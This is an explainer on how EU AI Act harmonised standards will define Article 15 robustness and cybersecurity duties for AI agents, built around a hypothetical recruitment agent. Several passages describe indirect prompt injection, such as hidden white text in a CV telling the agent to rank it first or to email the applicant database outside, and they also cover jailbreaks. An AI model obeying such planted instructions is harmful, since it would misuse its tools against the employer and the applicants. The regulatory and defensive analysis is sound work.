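# How harmonised standards will define adversarial robustness duties for AI agents under the EU AI Act

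## AI agents, high-risk systems and harmonised standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices and places few obligations on most systems beyond some transparency rules. Its heaviest technical requirements apply to high-risk systems; the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The provider, meaning the person or body that places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, must meet those requirements. One of them, Article 15, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act gives no figure for "appropriate".

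Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the documents that should supply the detail. Companies have begun to sell AI agents, which plan several steps and act through external tools such as email, databases or a web browser. An agent often reads material that strangers wrote and can act on it, so an attacker stands to gain more than a wrong answer. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail.

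### How an agent works and how people attack it

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside software, carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. They consider the calls to outside software the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

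A language model only produces text, so an agent needs surrounding software that turns some of that text into action. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format (for example, the name of an email tool with a recipient, a subject and a message), the software runs the tool. It then adds the result, such as a database record or the text of a web page, to the model's input, and the model produces its next step. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it. Because the model has no direct access to the database or mail server, the developer can place limits in the ordinary code between request and tool. But the results enter the model's input as text alongside the user's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell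 the two apart.

A recruitment agent will serve as the example from here on. A software company builds it on another developer's general-purpose model and sells it to employers. Its tools open the CVs that applicants upload, query the employer's applicant database, and send email from the employer's account. A recruiter asks it to shortlist five people for an accounting post and invite them to interview. The agent opens each CV, checks whether the person has applied before, ranks the applicants, and sends the invitations and rejections. The software company is the provider, and the employer is the deployer, the Act's term for anyone who uses a system under their own authority in a professional capacity. Similar products are already on sale; Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that rank candidates, book interviews through a calendar and hold the first screening chat.

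The employer cannot control what applicants put in their CVs, which leaves the system open to several kinds of attack. An adversarial example is an input altered, often in ways a person would not notice, to make a model give a wrong result, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels or a weak CV reworded to rank higher. Prompt injection targets models that follow written instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions, for instance telling a chatbot to ignore its operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in content that the system later reads, such as a document or web page, and the user may never see them. An applicant might add white text on a white background telling the model to rank their CV first. An attacker might also tell it to email the applicant database to an outside address, in which case the harm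 comes from what the system does with its tools rather than from a bad ranking.

### Which agents the duties reach

The Act has no legal category for agents, and according to Nannini and colleagues, neither do the draft standards. The European Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover agents, according to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a short answer on its help desk for the Act. Under Article 3(1), an AI system operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect its physical or virtual surroundings.

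Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the Act's definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions. This worry has some force where an agent's actions matter far more than what it tells its user. However, a tool call is itself an output, and the words "such as" leave the Act's list of outputs open. There is little doubt about the recruitment agent, because a ranking of applicants is a recommendation on any reading. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

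The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, introduced the phrase "Agentic AI" into the law. The phrase appears in a new Annex XIV, as one of the codes for technologies that a notified body (an outside organisation designated to assess products) may examine. The code creates no duties for providers of agents. It would also matter little to the recruitment agent, because the only uses from the Act's own high-risk list that appear in Annex XIV are biometric.

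So classification follows use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the two routes in Article 6:

- Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws in Annex I, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment.
- Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes employment, credit scoring and biometrics.

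Few office agents will be classified as high-risk through the product route. The 2026 amendment also narrowed that route. Software used only for convenience, user assistance or automation unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The recruitment agent falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers systems for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission's *Employment* page includes automated job matching and ranking tools in this category. Under *Recital 57* of the Act, such systems are high-risk because they may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. The same software sold to summarise meetings is usually not high-risk, but point 4 applies if the meetings are job interviews and the summaries score the candidates. Similarly, in the survey by Nannini and colleagues,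 a customer service agent that answers questions and processes refunds is not high-risk unless it feeds into credit or insurance decisions, and an accounting agent becomes high-risk if it assesses someone's creditworthiness.

The legal test for use is the system's "intended purpose", which depends on how the provider presents it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's consultation draft of guidelines, dated 19 May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose is then taken to include them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. Read literally, the draft could cover many more agents than Annex III suggests at first sight, including general office agents marketed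 as able to do almost anything. The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard treats them as a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach, which it expects national authorities to follow too.

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk requirements by splitting its product into components that read CVs, rank candidates and send email, then claiming that only the ranker is high-risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines prevent this by assessing the system as a whole, including agents that coordinate linked actions. They exclude only components that are genuinely separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose. The CV reader would not be excluded, because the ranking depends on it. This makes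 sense for security, since hostile text enters through the CV reader and causes harm in other components.

Article 6(3) provides another exemption from high-risk classification. A provider may declare that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, if it documents its reasoning and registers the system. But the exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants on their personal data very likely counts as profiling.

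An employer can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing what an agent is used for. Suppose a company buys an office agent whose provider has clearly ruled out its use in hiring, then uses it to screen applicants. Under Article 25, the company has changed the agent's intended purpose and takes on the provider's obligations, including those in Article 15. The original provider would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, but the amended article lifts that duty if the provider had clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The employer could then be legally responsible for the robustness of software whose inner workings it cannot inspect.

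Article 15 does not apply to agents that are not high-risk. An assistant that sorts email reads as much untrusted text as the recruitment agent, and a successful prompt injection could do as much harm. But the Act's rules for it are the general prohibitions and, if it interacts with people or generates content, the transparency rules. Other EU laws on data protection and product security may also apply.

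### The agent and the model beneath it

The recruitment agent runs on a model that another company trained, and the Act regulates the two separately. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains at least one such model, and the interface around it is usually enough to make the whole an AI system. Chapter V of the Act sets duties for the model's developer, and Chapter III sets duties for the agent's provider if the agent is high-risk.

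The model developer must meet documentation and copyright duties, as well as risk management duties if the model poses "systemic risk". A model is in that category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations or if the Commission designates it, and the Commission may consider the model's autonomy and tool use when deciding. Fulfilling these duties does not satisfy Article 15. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, points out that a model provider's compliance work does not cover the downstream company's agent. For example, a developer may have trained its model to resist injected instructions, but it did not decide that the recruitment agent could email any address.

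The agent's provider still depends on the model's developer for information. Article 25(4), as amended, requires the two to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. If the same company or group makes both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the agent. Otherwise, supervision falls mainly to national authorities.

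### When the duties start

High-risk duties do not apply yet. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Parliament and Council signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records its publication on 24 July, as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and its entry into force three days later. Article 113 now sets these dates:

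| Route into the high-risk class | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act treats systems already on the market more leniently. Under the amended Article 111(2), a recruitment agent that its provider lawfully placed on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the Act only once its design changes significantly. If the agent is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The meaning of "significantly" matters a lot for agents because their providers often replace the underlying model. A recital of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not foresee in the first conformity assessment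 and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This test is hard to apply to an older system, which never had such an assessment, and it is unclear whether moving the agent to a newer model would end the exemption.

The European Parliament and Council say the postponement happened partly because national authorities were not ready and partly because the standards were late.

### What a harmonised standard is

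A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request to support EU law. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts those for the AI Act. The standards are voluntary, so the provider of the recruitment agent may protect it by its own methods, but if an authority asks, the provider must itself show that the result is "appropriate" under Article 15. If it follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take the system to meet the requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. This gives a small company without a legal department a strong reason to follow the standard, even where its own engineers would have chosen differently. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research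 service updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. The drafts on robustness (prEN 18229-2) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282) were still in development.

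## How a draft standard becomes a presumption of conformity

The presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the AI Act comes at the end of a long procedure. The Commission requests a standard, and experts in JTC 21 draft it. The national standards bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC then comment and vote on the draft. The two organisations publish the result, and the Commission decides whether to cite it.

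### The Commission's request

The current request, M/613, is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), adopted on 23 June 2025 as C(2025) 3871. It replaced M/593, a 2023 request that predated the final text of the Act. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, in which case the decision lapses, but they had accepted M/593 and treat M/613 as an amendment to it.

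M/613 requests standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. It splits Article 15 into accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires CEN and CENELEC to keep the three consistent. The robustness work must cover every element of Article 15(4), and the cybersecurity work must cover every element of Article 15(5). Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". A clause requiring the provider of the recruitment agent to test it "sufficiently" against hostile CVs would be unlikely to meet that condition.

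The request also requires the standards to reflect the state of the art, which M/613 defines as consolidated findings accepted as good practice. This does not necessarily include experimental research. Much of the work on protecting agents from indirect prompt injection is recent, so the drafters could leave some of it out and still meet the Commission's request.

The Commission gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August 2025, ten weeks after it adopted the decision, although they had reported significant delays almost a year earlier. They missed the deadline in all ten areas. M/613 requires them to report progress every three months but sets no penalty for lateness. It expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission would presumably have to extend or replace it for any standard unfinished by then. The Commission already did this once when it adopted M/613, partly to give the 2023 request a later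 expiry date.

### Drafting, enquiry and vote

Experts apply to join JTC 21 through their national standards body and draft the standards in working groups. European Commission officials attend but have no vote and do not write text. They explain the law to the experts and warn them about problems that could later prevent citation. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, the Commission said seven officials were registered as observers and counsellors, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

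Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open the enquiry. Any interested party can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote. Under the normal procedure, JTC 21 then revises the draft based on the comments, and the national bodies vote again on the final text (the Formal Vote). The national bodies can block a draft at either vote.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed this procedure for the AI Act standards at a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025. The aim is to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish "six of the most delayed drafts". The working groups then receive those drafts for information and final comments before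 the enquiry. The boards also agreed that a draft can skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry result is positive. In that case, JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it starts preparing immediately after publication.

CEN and CENELEC did not name the six drafts in their announcement. They mentioned only prEN 18286, on quality management, by number. It was probably not one of the six, because its enquiry was due to open within weeks and the six still needed finishing. The robustness and cybersecurity drafts are likely candidates, because six drafts would make up most of the unfinished work under M/613. The wording suggests that other drafts in the package may also skip the vote, since CEN and CENELEC made this depend on a positive enquiry, not on the drafting group's work.

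Suppose a national body comments during the enquiry that the cybersecurity draft has too little on attacks on agents through instructions hidden in uploaded documents. If the enquiry vote is positive anyway, CEN and CENELEC can publish the draft without the change, and that version creates the presumption once the Commission cites it. An improved version would need its own citation later. A national body that considers the gap serious would have to vote against the whole draft at the enquiry, because it might not get another vote. However, providers get no presumption from a standard that is still awaiting a vote when their duties begin. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

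### The Commission's review and the citation

After a positive vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and its prefix changes from prEN to EN. It still has no special status under the Act. Adam Leon Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, points out that the standards bodies "can theoretically adopt standards that are gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". The Commission's review is meant to catch such failures.

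The Commission relies on outside consultants to assess standards for some other laws, but for the AI Act it has chosen to use its own staff, from the AI Office with support from its Joint Research Centre. They work from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission, a standard should be consistent with EU law and not reinterpret it. It should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. The last criterion is an awkward fit for a quality management standard, which regulates how a company organises its work, but the Commission has cited one anyway.

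If a standard fails the review, the Commission can refuse to cite it but cannot rewrite the technical content, which CEN and CENELEC decide. The Commission has said it would then reconsider writing its own rules, called common specifications. If the standard passes, the Commission adopts an implementing decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

A member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection to a cited standard, arguing that it does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

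### What the presumption covers

Each harmonised standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements it covers, and the presumption of conformity extends only to those requirements. This annex is called Annex Z in M/613 and Annex ZA in the AI Act standards. Under M/613, a reader must be able to tell which clauses are necessary for compliance, and the annex must list any relevant requirement, or part of one, that the standard does not cover. If a definition in the standard differs from the Act's, the annex must state that the Act's definition prevails.

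Suppose the provider of the recruitment agent follows a cited cybersecurity standard, and Annex ZA records that the standard does not cover attacks hidden in documents. Authorities would presume that the agent meets the parts of Article 15(5) that the standard covers. The provider would still need its own evidence that the agent can withstand a CV with hidden instructions.

Standards often refer to other standards, which complicates the mapping. If a cited standard requires the use of another document, only the parts it refers to become part of the route to compliance. Under M/613, CEN and CENELEC must avoid chains of such references. They also may not present a clause that only points to another standard as covering the requirements addressed there. Smith notes that the draft quality management standard avoided binding references so that companies could choose their own technical methods.

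According to the European Commission, public authorities bear the burden of rebutting the presumption. An authority might upload test CVs to the recruitment agent and find that a hidden instruction makes it send the applicant database to an outside address. The authority could then argue that the agent falls short of Article 15 even though the provider followed every clause of the standard. If it instead found that the provider never carried out the tests in the standard, there would be no presumption to rebut. A successful rebuttal affects only that system. The standard keeps its citation, and other providers can keep relying on it until the Commission restricts or withdraws the reference.

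A provider that relies on any other standard, or on its own specification, must explain in its documentation how the chosen method satisfies the Act. Smith expects this route to be particularly important until the Commission cites the harmonised standards. It is so far the only route for Article 15.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

The presumption matters most when no outsider checks the system before it goes on sale. Under Article 43, that is the case for most Annex III uses, including recruitment. The provider of the recruitment agent checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The first outsider to examine the provider's reasoning may be a national authority, perhaps after a complaint or an incident, when employers are already using the agent.

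If a provider has followed a cited standard, an authority that disputes its compliance bears the burden of proof. So if the drafters leave out an attack, the provider may not test for it, and the authority has no particular reason to look. A good standard makes such gaps less likely, because it may be the only detailed description of adequate testing that a small provider reads.

A notified body adds a check before sale by examining the provider's documentation. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and it can refuse a certificate. It also applies the presumption of conformity, so a cited standard will shape what it asks for. But an experienced assessor may notice that an agent both reads strangers' documents and can send email, and ask what risks that combination creates.

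For biometric systems, applying the standard can also affect who carries out the assessment. A provider of a biometric system on the Annex III list may do the assessment itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must do it. In M/613, the Commission accordingly requests a conformity assessment standard that works in both situations.

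### EN 18286 and the state of the other standards

So far one standard, EN 18286:2026, has gone through the whole process. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires providers to have, which is the set of documented policies and procedures they follow to design, test and monitor their systems.

The European Commission ruled out adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, although doing so would have saved time. It did so because the standard and the Act use "risk" differently and have different overall aims for the management system. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office first indicated a mismatch in May 2024. JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard in Working Group 2, whose convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an association of small firms' representatives.

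Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026. On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first published standard supporting the Act. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cites the standard, and the citation took effect on 14 October 2026. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The 14 October date matters to providers because the presumption of conformity comes from the decision in the Official Journal, not from the announcement.

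Even standards bodies do not always make these distinctions clear. In July 2026, BSI, the British standards body, promoted its edition of the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The Commission had not yet cited the standard, and its later citation did not create a presumption of conformity with the whole Act.

The provider of the recruitment agent can now use EN 18286 to show that it has the procedures Article 17 requires. The consumer organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard covers cybersecurity measures, among other subjects. But a company can have a sound procedure for planning and recording security tests and still sell an agent that obeys instructions in a CV. Article 15 covers whether the agent resists attack well enough.

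The table follows the ten areas in M/613. The position for quality management comes from Digital Policy Alert, and the positions for the other nine come from the European Parliament's timeline, as updated on 21 October 2026.

| Area in M/613 | Provision of the Act | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | Not published by 21 October 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | Article 10 | Not published by 21 October 2026 |
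| Record keeping | Article 12 | Not published by 21 October 2026 |
| Transparency | Article 13 | Not published by 21 October 2026 |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Not published by 21 October 2026 |
| Accuracy (prEN 18229-2) | Article 15(3) | In development on 21 October 2026 |
| Robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Article 15(4) | In development on 21 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Article 15(5) | In development on 21 October 2026 |
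| Quality management (EN 18286) | Article 17 | Adopted 12 July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | Not published by 21 October 2026 |

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps take. Its enquiry was still a few weeks away in October 2025, so it took about eight months to go from enquiry to adoption and another three to be cited. A draft that entered its enquiry in December 2026 and moved at the same speed would be cited around November 2027, just before the duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December. Skipping the Formal Vote could save some time. But the technical standards may take longer to review, and Smith warns that citation can come months or even years after publication. A provider that waits for the Article 15 standards before designing its tests could have very little time to run them.

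### Who writes the standards, and how openly

The people who draft these standards in effect decide how much testing is enough, and the public cannot find out who most of them work for. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, say the EU faces a dilemma because it has strong reasons to leave detailed technical rules to private bodies, but the rules are too politically charged for it to give up control over them.

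Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, has pressed the Commission on this since late 2024, objecting that JTC 21 publishes neither minutes nor a list of participants. The Commission answered in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of the code of conduct that participants hear about at the start of each meeting. The code also protects confidentiality. Participants who use meeting information that is not in the official minutes may not reveal, without consent, who else took part or whom those people represent.

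The group took its complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting of rules that have legal effect and affect fundamental rights. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September, sent the Commission questions about its role, and asked to inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025).

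In February 2026, the Commission defended the system by arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts and minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their members. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive JTC 21 of their technical knowledge. That last point has some merit, since few people know how agents fail in practice better than the engineers who build them. But publishing the names of engineers' employers would not exclude anyone, and the Commission's objection to that was weaker, because it said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

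The evidence about the balance of JTC 21's membership is hard to judge. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. That counts against the claim that industry fills most of the seats. However, the figure combines four different groups, and an "independent" expert could be a consultant with industry clients, the kind of tie the complainant wanted to know about. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows only which national body appointed each expert. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the people drafting the clauses on attacks work for companies that sell agents.

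The Commission also told the complainant that the department responsible for AI did not receive agendas and minutes directly or hold documents showing affiliations. Yet it told the Ombudsman that five officials in that department's AI Office unit have access to the JTC 21 folders. Being able to read a document on someone else's platform may not count as holding it under the law on access to documents, but this distinction does little to reassure the public.

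Participation also depends on money and time. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standard-setting, and all four follow JTC 21. The Commission puts its average yearly funding for all their standardisation work, including AI, at about €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. Some have real influence. Small Business Standards leads the group that wrote EN 18286, the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS appears only to monitor the work. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, high costs and a lack of expertise in standardisation still hold such organisations back.

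In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC cited their published rules, which say that working documents should stay within the participating bodies but that every European standard goes through a public enquiry and then a Formal Vote. They added that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, an online group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The enquiry gives outsiders a real chance to comment on a finished draft. The Formal Vote is a less convincing safeguard here because the October 2025 decision allows drafts to skip it.

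In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the process but identified a legal gap. The Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished and approved harmonised standards, but had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

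The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, according to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that standards undergo a "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them. At that point, EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard the Commission had cited, so there was little evidence of how strictly it would review a technical standard on robustness or cybersecurity.

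The European Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome on 27 November. The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and cannot give orders to CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. Any change to what JTC 21 publishes will therefore depend on how hard the Commission presses them and what they agree to.

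## Accuracy and robustness: Article 15 and draft standard prEN 18229-2

Paragraphs 1 to 4 of Article 15 deal mainly with accuracy and robustness, and paragraph 5 deals with attacks. Accuracy is how often a system gets its task right, and robustness is how well it keeps doing so when conditions change or something goes wrong. JTC 21 first planned to cover both in prEN 18229-2, but has since moved them into two new drafts and now uses that number for transparency.

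### What the first four paragraphs require

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Other articles narrow "appropriate" a little. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) cites Article 8(1), under which the provider must consider the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9(5), which accepts that some risk will remain. The paper concludes that providers must keep reassessing the level. The appropriate level for the recruitment agent could therefore rise as better methods become normal practice, even if the product stays the same.

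"Consistently" is harder to define. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much a metric such as accuracy varies over time. An agent that handles 80% of its tasks correctly every month would count as consistent, while one that swings between 95% and 65% would not, although the average is the same. Some variation is unavoidable, and how much is acceptable depends on the use. A language model can also answer the same input differently each time, so the recruitment agent might rank the same CVs differently on Monday and Tuesday.

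Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that standards should not demand identical outputs. The provider would first measure the system under fixed settings, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results change. Two similar candidates could then swap places from one day to the next, provided that the share of qualified people on the shortlist stayed within stated limits. A laboratory can test this, but a candidate could still miss an invitation they would have received the day before.

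Article 15(2) requires the Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking bodies to "encourage" the development of benchmarks (shared tests that make systems comparable) and measurement methods. The Commission does not have to publish any, and the paragraph does not oblige providers to use them. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act also leaves open what counts as an appropriate benchmark and who should maintain it, and that benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

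Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Act does not define accuracy or prescribe how to measure it, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider chooses the metric. They read Annex IV as calling for at least two measurements: overall accuracy for the intended purpose, and accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom the system will be used.

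An agent's score can vary widely with the choice of metric. Suppose the provider tests the recruitment agent on 1,000 past applications, 50 of them from qualified people. The agent shortlists 40 applicants, of whom 30 are qualified. It has made the right decision on 970 applications, so its accuracy in the usual statistical sense is 97%, though an agent that rejected everyone would still score 95%. Its precision, the share of shortlisted people who are qualified, is 75%. Its recall, the share of qualified people who made the shortlist, is 60%.

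The metric also affects how robust the agent appears, because researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between normal and altered test data. Suppose the provider repeats the test with badly scanned CVs, and the agent shortlists only 18 of the qualified people along with the same ten unqualified ones. Accuracy falls only from 97% to 95.8%, but recall falls from 60% to 36%. Nolte and colleagues warn of this effect and want standards and Commission guidelines to set out how providers should choose a suitable measure.

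Article 15(4) requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. An agent's tool calls are an obvious source of faults. The mail server might send an invitation without confirming it, and the agent might then send it again. During an outage, the applicant database might return an empty result, and the agent might conclude that the person has never applied. The provider could have the surrounding software block duplicate emails. If the database fails, the software could also stop the task and alert the recruiter.

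The last part of Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn after sale. The provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. If the recruitment agent learned from hiring results, it would receive data on how the people it shortlisted performed but none on the people it rejected, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. Nolte and colleagues think this rule applies only to models that keep updating their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Providers of fixed models may still have to deal with feedback loops under Article 15(1), because these can reduce accuracy over time. Some agents fall between the two categories because their model stays fixed, but the software saves notes from past tasks and feeds them into later ones. These notes could affect a ranking in much the same way as parameter updates, so a provider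 would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

A guide to robustness by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives an example of a simple test for a system that detects false reports. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, changes 5% of the words at random using a general Spanish word list, and checks whether the classification stays the same. The provider of the recruitment agent could do this with CVs. AESIA notes that such a test only gives assurance about inputs close to the tested samples. Random changes are also a poor imitation of an attacker, who would look for the few words that change the result.

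### Accidents and attacks

Machine-learning researchers treat resistance to attack as part of robustness. They call this adversarial robustness and distinguish it from natural robustness, which is how well a system copes when inputs change for ordinary reasons, such as a hospital buying a new X-ray machine. The Act divides robustness by cause. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4) as covering unintended causes and Article 15(5) as covering deliberate ones, under the name of cybersecurity. Adversarial robustness is therefore mostly a cybersecurity duty in law.

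This division appeared fairly late. In 2019, the Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines that put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission's 2020 White Paper still grouped it with robustness and accuracy. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act was the first official document to assign attacks to cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the Act still uses the older meaning, in which technical robustness includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Recitals do not have the binding force of articles, but a provider who starts from Recital 27 could easily expect a robustness standard to cover attacks.

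The EU's Cybersecurity Act includes accidental threats in its definition of cybersecurity, whereas the AI Act classes accidental failures as a matter of robustness. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can create a presumption that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A provider's certificate could therefore cover accidental failures but probably not create that presumption for them. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety limits, are also hard to classify. Nolte and colleagues place them closer to cybersecurity, but Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties", and the person typing a jailbreak may be an ordinary user of the system.

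Sometimes only intent determines whether a failure falls under Article 15(4) or Article 15(5). Suppose an applicant for a security job quotes in her CV a prompt injection that she discovered. If the agent obeys the quoted sentence, nobody has attacked it, and the failure seems to fall under Article 15(4). If another applicant hides the same sentence in white text, the failure falls under Article 15(5). Both failures come from the same weakness and need the same repair.

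The legal standard may differ between errors and attacks, though. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness duty, which covers errors, is slightly stricter, and suggest that this is because providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over what outsiders do. The wording could also support the opposite reading, since "as possible" excuses providers from doing what is impossible. But Article 15(5) makes a similar allowance for attacks by requiring solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so the difference in practice is probably small.

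The division matters more for the standards, because a robustness standard could cover every element of Article 15(4) without including any attack tests. Following that standard would then create no presumption that the agent resists hostile CVs.

### What is known of the drafts

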